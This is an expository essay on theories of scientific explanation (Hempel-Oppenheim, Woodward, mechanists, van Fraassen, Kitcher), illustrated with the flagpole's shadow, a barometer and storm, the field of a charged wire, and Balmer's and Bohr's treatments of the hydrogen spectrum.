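# What makes a prediction or theory explainable: counterfactual dependence, motivated numbers and visible internals

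## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as seeing inside

Philosophers of science who study explanation ask what an account of an event or pattern must contain, besides being true, to explain why it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining how it develops or behaves. A correct prediction can also fail to explain. A fisherman can learn from a tide table that high water will come at ten past four without knowing that the sea rises because of the pull of the moon and the sun.

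A model's *internals* are the parts, equations, weights or steps between its inputs and its outputs. A person can see all of them and still lack an explanation, or have a good explanation without seeing any. Whether someone has an explanation depends on what counts as one, and three accounts of explanation are most relevant to models.

### Derivation from laws

When a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column first drops a little, then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks into the extra room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) used this as their opening example in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* and named the two parts of an explanation. The *explanandum* is what needs explaining, here the drop and the rise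 (strictly, in their account, the sentence that describes them). The *explanans* is what does the explaining, and it includes both particular conditions, such as the tube being glass and the water being hot, and general laws, such as those for the expansion of glass and mercury.

Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") sets four conditions for an explanation. The explanandum, the statement of what is to be explained, must follow logically from the explanans, the statements that explain it. The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs, it must be testable by observation or experiment, and its sentences must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim deliberately required truth rather than strong evidence. On their view, an account that was once well supported but later turned out false was never an explanation, though people had good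 reason to think it was.

The weakness of this account is that it doesn't say how to tell a law from an accidental truth. In Hempel's examples, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure explains why a particular gas expanded, but even if every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, that wouldn't explain why any of them was bald. Hempel looked for a general test to separate the two but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found none that satisfied him.

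On this model, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether someone assembles the laws and conditions after or before the mercury moves. Hempel and Oppenheim went further and held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who knew its laws and conditions in time could have used them to predict the event. To explain an event is then to show that such a person should have expected it. This is not enough, because one can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height.

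Most why-questions also include a contrast, stated or implied. A *contrastive why-question* has the form "why this rather than that?", and the alternative determines what counts as an answer. The mercury dropped at first, rather than rising at once, because the glass warms before the mercury does. It ended above its old mark, rather than back at it, because mercury expands more than glass. Both answers come from the same derivation, but neither answers the other question. The derivation does not show which premise is relevant to which contrast, a gap that matters to Bas van Fraassen's later theory of explanation.

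### What would have changed the result

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, accepts that many explanations have the form of a derivation, but also requires an explanation to show how the result would have differed if the conditions had differed. It must answer what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions, or *what-if questions* for short. Each true answer describes a *counterfactual dependence*, meaning that the result would have been different if the cited factor had been different.

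The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), which Woodward co-wrote, sets out three requirements for an explanation on this interventionist account. An explanation needs a true causal generalisation that links a cause variable C to an effect variable E. It also needs initial conditions, the value that C actually had, from which the actual value of E follows. Finally, the generalisation must give the right value of E for other values that C might have had. The first two requirements look much like Hempel and Oppenheim's model, with "law" softened to "generalisation", and the third is new.

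Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long straight wire with positive charge spread evenly along it. Coulomb's law gives the field of a small charge dq at a distance s:

dE = (1/4πε₀)(dq/s²)

Here ε₀ is a constant of nature, about 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. Cut the wire into short pieces and pick a point at a distance r from it. Each piece to the left of that point has a twin equally far to the right, and the parts of their fields that run along the wire cancel. What survives points straight out from the wire, and it is a fraction r/s of each contribution. Adding these up over the whole wire gives

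E = λ/(2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre. For λ = 1 nanocoulomb per metre and r = 0.1 metres, the field comes to about 180 volts per metre.

For Hempel and Oppenheim, this is already an explanation, since the number follows from a law and some conditions. Woodward is interested in what else the same reasoning shows. Doubling the distance to 0.2 metres halves the field to 90 volts per metre, while doubling the charge per metre at the original distance raises it to 360. If a small sphere carrying one nanocoulomb, as much as one metre of the wire held, replaces the wire, Coulomb's law and the same summation give E = Q/(4πε₀r²) outside the sphere, where Q is its total charge and r is the distance from its centre. The field is then about 900 volts per metre at 0.1 metres and about 225 at 0.2 metres, a quarter as strong at twice the distance. The conductor's shape therefore affects both the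 field's strength and how it falls with distance. Painting the original wire red, with paint that carries no charge, leaves the field at 0.1 metres unchanged at 180 volts per metre.

A *difference-maker* is a factor whose change would change what is being explained. Charge, distance and shape are difference-makers for the electric field around a charged conductor. The conductor's colour is irrelevant, and Woodward adds that so are whether it is copper or iron and which experimenter built it. An explanation should cite only the difference-makers.

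When asking what would have been different, Woodward counts only changes that come about through an *intervention*, which is a change to one factor that affects the result, if at all, only through that factor. In the full version, the change in the factor must be due entirely to the intervention, and the intervention must not reach the result by another route or be correlated with the result's other causes. A barometer shows why this restriction is needed. When the air pressure falls, the barometer drops and a storm follows. Had the barometer stood higher, there would in one sense have been no storm, because the air pressure would have been higher too, but the barometer does not explain the storm. Turning the barometer's needle by hand meets Woodward's conditions, and the storm still comes. An intervention need not involve a person, so an insect that jams the needle would also count.

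This definition uses causal terms throughout, and Woodward grants that it cannot reduce causation to something simpler. It is still usable, because one can find out what moved the needle without already knowing whether its movement causes storms.

### Invariance and depth

An answer to a what-if question is only as reliable as the generalisation behind it. If all the coins in someone's pocket happen to be dimes, adding a penny does not turn it into a dime, so the generalisation fails under that intervention. A relationship is *invariant* if it continues to hold under a range of interventions. Woodward requires explanatory generalisations to be invariant, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim required them to be laws.

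Invariance has the advantage of coming in degrees. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. A plant's height may rise by a steady amount for each extra unit of water and of fertiliser, as long as the changes are modest. Nobody would call the plant equation a law of nature, and it fails if the plant is heated to 1000°C, but for Woodward it still explains within its range. Coulomb's law also has a range, since it breaks down at distances so small that quantum effects matter, and on this view it differs from the plant equation only in degree. That seems right about physics, where few working equations hold without limit. But the view also counts very limited generalisations as explanatory, and Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) concede in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that the plant equation explains only minimally.

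Their paper is about what makes some explanations deeper than others, and its best example is a falling body. Galileo's law for a body dropped near the ground is h = 4.9t², with the height h in metres and the time t in seconds, so a stone takes one second to fall 4.9 metres. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation give the same answer from the earth's mass M, its radius R and the gravitational constant G, because the acceleration at the surface is GM/R². Hempel and Oppenheim had also used this pair, and held that deriving Galileo's law from Newton's laws explains why Galileo's law holds.

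Hitchcock and Woodward argue that Newton's theory explains more deeply than Galileo's formula because it answers more what-if questions. If the earth had twice its mass and the same radius, the stone would take about 0.7 seconds to fall. On Mars, which is smaller and much lighter, it would take about 1.6 seconds. A stone let go one earth-radius above the ground would start out with a quarter of the usual acceleration. Galileo's formula has no term for any of these changes. It treats the planet's mass and size as fixed, while Newton's theory makes them variables. They suggest this may be the most fundamental way in which one generalisation can explain more deeply than another.

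Depth in this sense is different from breadth. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, produces a statement that covers more systems than either law alone. But it adds nothing about what the pressure of a gas depends on, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as no deeper than Boyle's law. A deeper theory can also predict less accurately. A theory of plant growth might include a dozen more factors and still match measured heights less closely than the simple equation fitted to them.

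Galileo's law also contains the bare number 4.9, which an experimenter gets by timing falls and then uses to describe falls. In Newton's theory the same number is half of GM/R², and GM can be calculated approximately from the moon's distance and the time it takes to orbit, so someone could arrive at 4.9 without dropping anything. We can call this *quantitative motivation*, though the term is not established, meaning grounds for a number in a theory other than the data the number is used to fit. A theory can explain without having such grounds for every number in it. Physicists measure G and have no derivation of it, but they can still use Newton's theory to answer what-if questions.

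### Mechanisms

Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model, published in 1984, requires an explanation to describe what happens between cause and effect, which neither of the accounts so far does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts it with Hempel's theory, which deals only in logical form, whereas Salmon's requires real processes and entities that connect the explanans to the explanandum. Almost all of Salmon's examples came from physics, such as collisions between billiard balls.

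Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, applied the idea to biology. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. More loosely, a *mechanism* is a set of organised parts whose activities together produce a phenomenon. When one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, whose voltage then changes. Machamer and colleagues hold that describing these steps explains the signal. They represent a mechanism as A→B→C and emphasise the arrows, which stand for activities. If nobody can name the activity behind an arrow, the explanation has a gap. They think Salmon's model is too thin on activities, because describing processes that meet and exchange some conserved quantity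 leaves out most of what biologists know about binding, unwinding or diffusing.

Mechanists and interventionists disagree most clearly over results like those of a drug trial. Suppose a randomised trial establishes that a drug makes more patients recover. The result answers the question of what would have happened without the drug, which is that fewer patients would have recovered. Woodward, an interventionist, thinks such answers are enough for an explanation, as long as they cover a range of changes. For a mechanist, the trial still leaves unexplained how the drug works. It gives us only a *phenomenal model*, which reproduces the relation between inputs and outputs but leaves out whatever lies between them.

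Framing explanations as answers to contrastive questions removes some of the disagreement. A drug trial can explain why treated patients did better than untreated ones, but not how the drug works or why it works where a similar one fails. The two camps also borrow from each other. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions of mechanisms support counterfactuals. For example, if a single base in a stretch of DNA were changed and the machinery that builds proteins ran as usual, a different protein would result. Craver has since used Woodward's account to explain what it is for the parts of a mechanism to affect one another. Stuart Glennan, another mechanist, instead defines causation in terms of mechanisms. Mechanists disagree among themselves, as well as with others, about how much detail a description of a mechanism must include.

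### Three ways of seeing inside

*Visibility* is access to the internals, whether or not anyone understands them. People who say they can "see inside" a model may mean any of three things.

Suppose a program computes the field of the charged wire by cutting the wire into a million pieces and adding up their contributions. With patience, someone who has the code can also follow each step and check every multiplication. Following the steps has some value, and Machamer and colleagues hold that an unbroken chain of stages makes a mechanism intelligible. But a reader could check a million sums, find them all correct, and never notice that the components parallel to the wire cancel in pairs, which is why the field points straight outwards. Understanding what the parts do also requires knowing what each one contributes, and so what would happen if that part alone were different.

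Woodward has an example, with equations taken from a textbook by Duncan, that shows how far apart following and grasping can lie. It is easier to picture with two rooms and some invented numbers. Each room has a heater, and two ducts join the rooms, one carrying warmth each way. In suitable units, room A's temperature equals the setting of its own heater plus half of room B's temperature, and the same goes for B with the letters swapped:

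A = heater A + 0.5 × B
B = heater B + 0.5 × A

Solve these together and a second pair of equations comes out, with the ducts gone:

A = 1.33 × heater A + 0.67 × heater B
B = 0.67 × heater A + 1.33 × heater B

Both pairs give the same temperatures for every setting of the heaters, so no record of settings and temperatures, however long, could be evidence for one over the other.

The two pairs give different predictions under intervention. If a stove holds room A one degree warmer than before, the first pair predicts that room B warms by half a degree. The second, read as an account of what causes what, predicts no change in room B. Blocking the duct from B to A changes only one number in the first pair, from 0.5 to 0, but it changes all four numbers in the second, to 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. Woodward argues that if each term in a model stands for something that can change on its own, we understand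 the system as we understand a machine with separate parts.

The second pair of equations is completely visible. It has four numbers and the arithmetic is simple, but none of the numbers corresponds to a duct. A neural network is visible in the same sense to anyone who has the file of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how strongly each signal counts. Having the file is not enough to tell whether any weight or group of weights has a function that someone could describe. Even someone who fully understood how a model works might know very little about the rooms.

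### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose a box reads a barometer and lights a lamp marked "storm" whenever the needle falls below a set level. One evening the lamp lights, and the next day a storm arrives. The *output* is what a model produces, here the lit lamp. The *outcome* is the event in the world that the output concerns, here the storm.

The model gave this output, a lit lamp, because the needle was below the set level. Pushing the needle up by hand turns the lamp off, so the lamp does depend on the needle, and this dependence passes Woodward's test. Every wire and other part inside the box is relevant to why the model gave this output.

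The needle, the set level and the lamp don't explain why the storm occurs, because no intervention on any of them would stop it. The explanation lies in the falling air pressure and whatever drives it. An engineer could explain everything the lamp does without explaining the weather, though doing so might give a hint about where to look.

The box is reliable because a fall in air pressure both lowers the needle and brings the storm, so the needle tracks storms without causing them. Explaining this reliability requires knowing about both the box and the atmosphere. The explanation also helps predict where the box will fail. If someone carries it up a mountain, the needle will sink and the lamp will light even though no storm is coming. Anyone who knows why the box worked in the valley will expect this, but ten years of correct forecasts there would not reveal the problem.

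## A flagpole and its shadow: a correct derivation that does not explain

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground, and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. The length of the shadow, l, follows from the height of the pole, h, and the angle of the sun, α:

l = h / tan α = 10 / 0.577 = 17.3 metres

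Most people would accept this as an explanation of why the shadow is 17.3 metres long. But the equation also works the other way round:

h = l × tan α = 17.3 × 0.577 = 10 metres

The second calculation is just as rigorous, but the shadow's length of 17.3 metres does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Bas van Fraassen (1980) observes in *The Scientific Image* that the shadow explains, at most, how someone came to know the height or could check it.

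In *Explanation*, Woodward credits the example to a 1966 paper by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. The puzzle, which philosophers call explanatory asymmetry, goes back to Aristotle, who noted that the planets' nearness explains why they don't twinkle, not the other way around. Van Fraassen gives a modern example from physics, the red shift. According to accepted theory, a galaxy is receding from us if and only if its light is shifted towards the red. Each fact is good evidence for the other, but the galaxy's motion explains the shift, and the shift doesn't explain the motion.

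### What the deductive-nomological model lets through

Both flagpole calculations meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, and they even use the same law. The model has no condition about direction.

The barometer from the previous section raises a different problem. Suppose, for simplicity, that the barometer falls sharply when and only when a storm is coming. From that generalisation and this evening's fall, we can derive that a storm is coming. The premises are true and testable, and the derivation needs the generalisation. But the fall does not explain the storm, because low air pressure causes both. The model does not rule out such cases, since its conditions require only a logical connection between the explanans and the explanandum.

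In Wesley Salmon's 1971 example, a man called John Jones regularly takes birth control pills. All men who do this fail to become pregnant, so Jones fails to become pregnant. Again the derivation is sound and depends on the generalisation, but the pills are irrelevant because Jones would not have become pregnant without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* adds a similar case from Henry Kyburg, in which table salt touched by a witch's wand dissolves in water, as all such salt does.

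A defender of the model could deny that the statements about barometers and pills are laws, but Hempel never found a general test for whether a statement is a law. This defense also wouldn't help with the flagpole, because nobody doubts the laws of optics.

A reader can check every premise and every line of arithmetic in these derivations and find no mistake, but still can't tell from the steps alone which of the two flagpole calculations explains something.

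Salmon's first repair was to replace derivation with probability. A factor is *statistically relevant* to an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability, given everything else that matters. The pills are then irrelevant, because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without them. The barometer reading is also irrelevant once the pressure is known. If storms follow on 80 of every 100 days with low pressure, for example, that proportion stays the same whatever the barometer reads.

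This rules out irrelevant factors but does not establish the direction of causation. As Woodward points out, the probabilities would be the same in a world where a falling needle lowered the air pressure and the low pressure then brought the storm. In that world the needle would be part of the explanation. Probabilities alone cannot distinguish that world from ours, and Salmon gave up the purely statistical account in favour of the causal-mechanical one.

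### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Van Fraassen argues that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context. He thinks it was a mistake to look only at the relation between theory and fact for what makes a derivation explanatory. An explanation answers a why-question, and the wording often doesn't settle which question someone is asking.

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam did it rather than Eve, why he chose the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than handing it back. "Because he was hungry" answers only the last. However, *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the plain question and the contrastive one, properly understood, are equivalent.

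For van Fraassen a why-question Q has three parts, which he writes as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- The *topic* P is the statement whose truth the questioner wants explained, such as "the shadow is 17.3 metres long".
- The *contrast class* X is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, here the various lengths the shadow might have had.
- The *relevance relation* R fixes what sort of reason the questioner wants.

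The relevance relation is the least familiar of these. When someone asks why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" is a good answer if they want to know what drives the flow, and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" is a good answer if they want to know what the flow is for. The topic and the contrast class can be the same in both cases.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to the topic P and the contrast class X. "Because" means only that A bears this relation. Van Fraassen deliberately leaves out any claim about causes or about what would have happened otherwise, but if the questioner asks for a cause, R is a causal relation.

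Some why-questions deserve no answer. Whether a question arises depends on the background knowledge K of the people involved, which includes the scientific theories they accept. For it to arise, K must imply that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and K must not rule out an answer.

The standard example is paresis, a disease that strikes only people with untreated syphilis, and only a few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers don't, the doctor can reply that he had untreated syphilis. If everyone at the son's country club also had untreated syphilis, and she asks why he fell ill rather than the other members, medicine has no answer and the question should be rejected. Hempel's model has trouble with both versions, because paresis is improbable even with untreated syphilis, so the diagnosis never gives grounds to expect it. The change in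 contrast class, from brothers to club members, explains why the diagnosis seems to answer only the first question. Salmon finds no fault with this part of the theory in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*.

Van Fraassen also evaluates an answer A by how probable it is given what people know, how strongly it favours the topic over its rivals, and whether some other answer is more probable, favours the topic more, or makes A irrelevant. But anyone who asks why the shadow is 17.3 metres long already knows that it is, so that length has a probability of 1, which no answer can raise. People therefore have to set aside part of their knowledge before they judge an answer. Salmon objects that deciding which part to set aside brings back a problem already found in Hempel's statistical model and in Salmon's own.

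### The tower and the terrace

On this theory, the asymmetry of the flagpole comes from the relevance relation. When people ask why a pole has a certain height, they usually want to know how it came to be that high, and its shadow is not relevant to that. But if the asymmetry depends on context, a change of context should sometimes reverse it. Van Fraassen calls this a crucial test of his account and offers a short story, *The Tower and the Shadow*, as an example of such a reversal.

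A traveller having tea on the terrace of a French country house complains about the length of a tower's shadow. His host, an elderly chevalier, replies that he put up the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year, and the shadow's length follows from that height by the laws of optics. That night a housemaid gives the traveller a different explanation. She says the chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The tower had to be high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace.

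In her version, van Fraassen suggests, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Salmon replies that the chevalier's earlier desire for a shadow of that length explains the height, and that effects don't explain their causes even when someone acts on purpose. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) sets out a related complaint by Philip Kitcher. The original puzzle was whether the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the laws of optics could together explain the height. The story adds a premise about what the builder wanted, so it doesn't test that derivation.

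Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that van Fraassen recast the original problem as one about context and did not solve it in its original form. Van Fraassen introduces his tower story as a case where relevance shifts from one kind of efficient cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". If so, the change in context directs attention to a different cause, and the shadow on the terrace still explains nothing about the tower.

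### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon published a more general objection in 1987. Van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limit on what the relevance relation R may be, and in logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so anyone can make one up. For example, the topic could be the true statement that the flagpole is 10 metres high, and the contrast class could be that statement and its negation. We can then define R to hold only between the true statement that Paris is in France and this topic with its contrast class. The question of why the pole is 10 metres high then arises, and its only direct answer is that the pole is 10 metres high because Paris is in France.

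Their more vivid example, which Salmon repeats, is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than dying on another day that year or surviving the year. R is astral influence, and A describes the positions of the stars and planets when Kennedy was born. An ingenious enough astrologer can derive the date from A. The answer then gets the highest rating, because astronomers know those positions, the astrological theory strongly favours that day, and no other answer does better according to that theory.

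Van Fraassen has a reply in his own text, where he writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors could be relevant, and context determines which of those are. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, base their defence on this passage, following Alan Richardson. Astrology is not accepted science, so a scientist should reject the Kennedy question before anyone evaluates answers to it. Cani says the same about made-up relations like the one with Paris, which belong to no science.

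Salmon knew the passage and thought it insufficient. The formal theory contains no such restriction, and requiring R to be a genuine relevance relation reopens the question of what makes a relation genuine. Logical derivability is not enough, as the flagpole shows, and neither is a change in probability alone.

The defence works against astrology, at least for anyone who accepts present-day science, but it helps less with the flagpole. Optics is accepted science, and its equation lets us calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow. If accepted science also includes the claim that poles affect shadows and not the reverse, then the asymmetry comes from science, and context only determines when to mention it. Otherwise, the theory allows a sensible questioner to accept the shadow as the reason for the height.

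Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can find out which relations are objective only through their best theories, so a realist like Salmon who insists on objective relevance would accept and reject exactly the same explanations in practice. That seems right, but they would still disagree about a community whose best theories include astrology. On Lloyd and Anderson's account, people with no scientific grounds to exclude astral influence should not reject the Kennedy question. Salmon would say that the community's astrological explanation is wrong whatever its members believe.

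### Changing the pole and changing the shadow

On Woodward's interventionist account, the missing direction comes from how the world responds to interventions. Cutting the 10-metre pole to 5 metres shortens the shadow to 8.7 metres. But if a second lamp lights up the far end of the original shadow, leaving only 12 metres, the pole is still 10 metres high, although the backward formula would now give 6.9 metres. Changing the sun's angle, which the backward derivation also cites, doesn't affect the pole's height either. At 45 degrees, the shadow is 10 metres long and the pole is still 10 metres high.

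The barometer's needle has already failed this test. Jones's pills fail it too, because replacing them with sugar tablets wouldn't make him pregnant. In the tower example, the test shows that the chevalier's wish about the shadow explains the tower's height, which in turn explains the shadow. Had he wanted the shadow to reach only half as far, he would have built a lower tower. But if somebody installed floodlights on the terrace after the tower was built, the shadow would disappear and the tower would still be 175 feet high.

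Van Fraassen rejects the counterfactuals this test relies on. He argues that whether a counterfactual is true depends on what the speaker holds fixed, and that science doesn't dictate the choice. For example, someone who imagines a shorter pole under the same sun will agree that if the shadow had been 12 metres long, the pole would have been 6.9 metres high, but someone who imagines the lamp will not. Van Fraassen borrows Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal car crash. A town planner takes the state of the brakes as given and blames the tall shrubs at the bend. A carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and blames the brakes. They blame different things because each imagines changing what the other holds fixed.

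Woodward's definition of an intervention removes the ambiguity about the shadow because it allows only changes to the shadow that could not affect the pole except through the shadow, which rules out shortening the pole. The definition already relies on the concept of causation, so it would have done little to satisfy Hempel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted an account of causation in terms of laws.

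In the crash, both the shrubs and the brakes pass the interventionist test, because trimming the shrubs or mending the brakes might have saved the driver. Van Fraassen is right that which one people call "the cause" depends on their interests. The flagpole is different because its height does not depend on its shadow, whatever people's interests are.

Explanations that don't seem to be causal are a harder case for interventionism. Van Fraassen objected to Salmon's causal theory by pointing to laws that limit which states can exist together at one time. One example is Pauli's exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from being in the same state. Physicists use the principle to explain how electrons fill an atom, but no one could switch it off by changing an event or quantity. Interventionists have to either loosen the idea of an intervention for such cases or treat them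 as another kind of explanation.

### Fewer patterns, more conclusions

Kitcher proposed his own remedy in papers from 1981 and 1989. He kept Hempel's idea that explanations are derivations and added a condition on the whole collection of derivations. In his view, we understand the world better when we can derive more of what we know from fewer kinds of argument. He built on an idea from a 1974 paper by Michael Friedman, which Salmon describes as reducing the number of independent assumptions we have to make.

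Kitcher counts *argument patterns*. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a record of which lines are premises and which follow from others. Newton's derivations of the paths of planets, comets and cannonballs all fit one pattern, with different masses and starting positions in the blanks. The best set yields as many accepted conclusions as possible from as few patterns as possible. The patterns must also be strict, since a pattern whose blanks could hold anything would derive all conclusions without unifying them. A derivation explains only if its pattern belongs to the best set.

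People usually explain an ordinary object's size by describing how it came to be that size and what has happened to it since. A factory made the flagpole 10 metres long and nobody has shortened it. The same pattern of explanation works for tables, trees and crystals. Deriving sizes from shadows fails for a pipe buried underground, or for the flagpole itself on a moonless night. Since we need the pattern about origins anyway, a pattern that derives size from shadows would increase the number of patterns without adding any conclusions about size, so it doesn't belong in the best set. Deriving the shadow from the pole does belong there, because we need something like it to account for shadows.

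The same is true of the other cases. An explanation of storms by air pressure also covers storms over empty ocean, where there is no barometer. The ordinary biology of men covers both those who take the pills and those who don't.

Kitcher and Woodward therefore disagree about whether causation or explanation comes first. For Woodward, the forward derivation explains because the shadow depends causally on the pole. For Kitcher, we count the pole as the cause because the forward derivation belongs to the most unifying set of patterns. This gives Kitcher what Hempel wanted, an account of explanation that doesn't presuppose causation, but it makes the direction of explanation in the flagpole case depend on facts about other objects. If every object stood in bright light and cast a clear shadow, the shadow pattern would cover as many sizes as the pattern about origins, and Kitcher would lose part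 of his reason for rejecting it. Yet it is hard to believe that a flagpole's shadow would then explain its height.

An opponent can try something similar in the actual world. Even a buried pipe would cast a shadow of a definite length if somebody dug it up, stood it upright and lit it from 30 degrees. The opponent could derive the pipe's length from that disposition, and the new pattern of derivation would apply nearly as widely as the old one. A defender of Kitcher can answer that glass and glowing objects cast no ordinary shadow and would need patterns of their own. That may be enough to show that deriving lengths from shadows takes more patterns, but it seems an odd reason for the pipe's length not to depend on the shadow it would cast.

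Eric Barnes argued in 1992 that Kitcher's account cannot recover explanatory asymmetry, and planetary motion shows why this objection is serious. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' positions a year from now from their positions and velocities today. They also let us calculate today's positions from next year's positions and velocities. The two patterns of derivation use the same equations and cover the same planets, so neither seems to unify more than the other. Yet where Mars will be next year doesn't explain where it is tonight. An interventionist can account for this asymmetry, because a large enough push given to Mars tonight would change its position next year, while a push next year wouldn't change its position tonight.

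## The hydrogen spectrum: a formula that fits and a model that derives the numbers

When an electric discharge passes through a tube of thin hydrogen, the gas glows. A prism spreads sunlight into a continuous band of colours, but it splits the glow of hydrogen into separate lines, four of them easily visible. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for their wavelengths λ:

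λ = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4)

The whole number n is 3 for the first line, 4 for the second, and so on. For n = 3 the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is 656.21 nanometres, which is red. For n = 4 the fraction is 16/12 and the wavelength is 486.08 nanometres, which is blue-green. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured these wavelengths as 656.21 and 486.07 nanometres.

Balmer worked out the constant, 364.56, from Ångström's wavelengths for the four visible lines, and the formula matches all four to within about one part in 40,000. For n = 7 it gives a fifth line at 396.97 nanometres. Balmer did not know of this line and thought the formula might not hold there. Then a colleague told him that Vogel and Huggins had already measured several more hydrogen lines, including this one. The formula fits those to within a tenth of a percent.

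The formula predicts well, even for lines Balmer didn't know about, but it contains no physical quantity that anyone could change. The number n only counts the lines, and the constant was chosen to fit their wavelengths. Nobody can use the formula to find out why the constant is 364.56 rather than 300, or what would happen to the lines if the atom were heavier or sat in an electric field. Balmer guessed that other elements had their own constants, somehow related to their atomic weights, but thought they would be very hard to find.

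Wilholt (2005) points out in *Explaining Models* that even the list of hydrogen lines depended partly on the formula. Vogel's tubes contained traces of mercury and other substances, and he did not say which of the new lines belonged to hydrogen. Balmer's formula selected some faint lines and excluded stronger ones that matched no known substance. Physicists accepted this selection because they expected an element's lines to come from a single physical system and therefore to follow a single rule.

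Taking the reciprocal of both sides turns Balmer's formula into 1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²), where R is 4 divided by 364.56 nanometres. Janne Rydberg, another Swedish physicist, generalised it by allowing other whole numbers in place of the 2:

1/λ = R(1/b² − 1/a²), with a larger than b

With b = 3 the formula gives lines in the infrared, which Friedrich Paschen observed in 1908. When the formula is written for frequencies instead of wavelengths, the constant in front of the bracket is 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Like Balmer's constant, this number came from measuring the lines.

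### Deriving the lines from an atom

In 1911 Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus with electrons around it. Under the physics of the time, such an atom would collapse, because a circling electron should radiate constantly, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, assumed instead that an electron can stay in certain orbits without radiating. It gives off light only when it drops from one of these orbits to another, and the frequency ν of the light is the energy it loses divided by Planck's constant, h, which comes from Max Planck's earlier theory of the light from hot bodies.

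The simplest way to find the permitted orbits is to use a condition that Bohr (1915) gives for circular orbits in *On the Quantum Theory of Radiation and the Structure of the Atom*. The electron's angular momentum, which is its mass m times its speed v times the orbit's radius r, must be a whole number n times h/2π.

In the units Bohr used, a hydrogen nucleus and an electron, each with a charge of size e, attract each other with a force e²/r². This force keeps the electron in its circle, so

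mv²/r = e²/r²

The electron's energy of motion is then e²/2r and its potential energy is −e²/r, which add up to a total of −e²/2r. So far any radius is possible. But the condition mvr = nh/2π fixes the speed for each radius, and putting that speed into the equation above leaves only certain radii:

r = n²h²/(4π²me²)

Substituting these radii into the total energy gives

E = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²)

When the electron drops from orbit a to orbit b, the light carries away the difference between the two energies. Dividing that difference by h gives the frequency:

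ν = C(1/b² − 1/a²), where C = 2π²me⁴/h³

This is Rydberg's formula. The red line comes from electrons that drop from the third orbit to the second, and the blue-green line from electrons that drop from the fourth to the second.

The derivation also shows that the pattern of the lines depends on how the force on the electron changes with distance. If the force grew in proportion to distance, as a spring's pull does, the same steps would give evenly spaced energies, and no squares of whole numbers would appear. *Micro-level model explanation and counterfactual constraint* (Schindler, 2022) describes a kind of explanation that fits this case, in which a model of microscopic parts makes a regularity physically necessary in one particular form and so rules out other forms.

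### Grounds for the constant

Bohr calculated C from the measurements available in 1913. In his units, the electron's charge was 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, its charge-to-mass ratio was 5.31 × 10¹⁷, and h was 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷. These values give C = 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second. The spectrum gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵, so his result was about 6% low.

Bohr attributed the gap to experimental error in the three inputs, and later measurements confirmed this. His value for the charge was about 2% too small, which lowered the result by about 10% because the charge enters the formula four times directly and a fifth time through the mass. His value for Planck's constant was also about 2% too small, which raised the result by about 6% because the constant is cubed in the denominator. With modern values, the same formula gives 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

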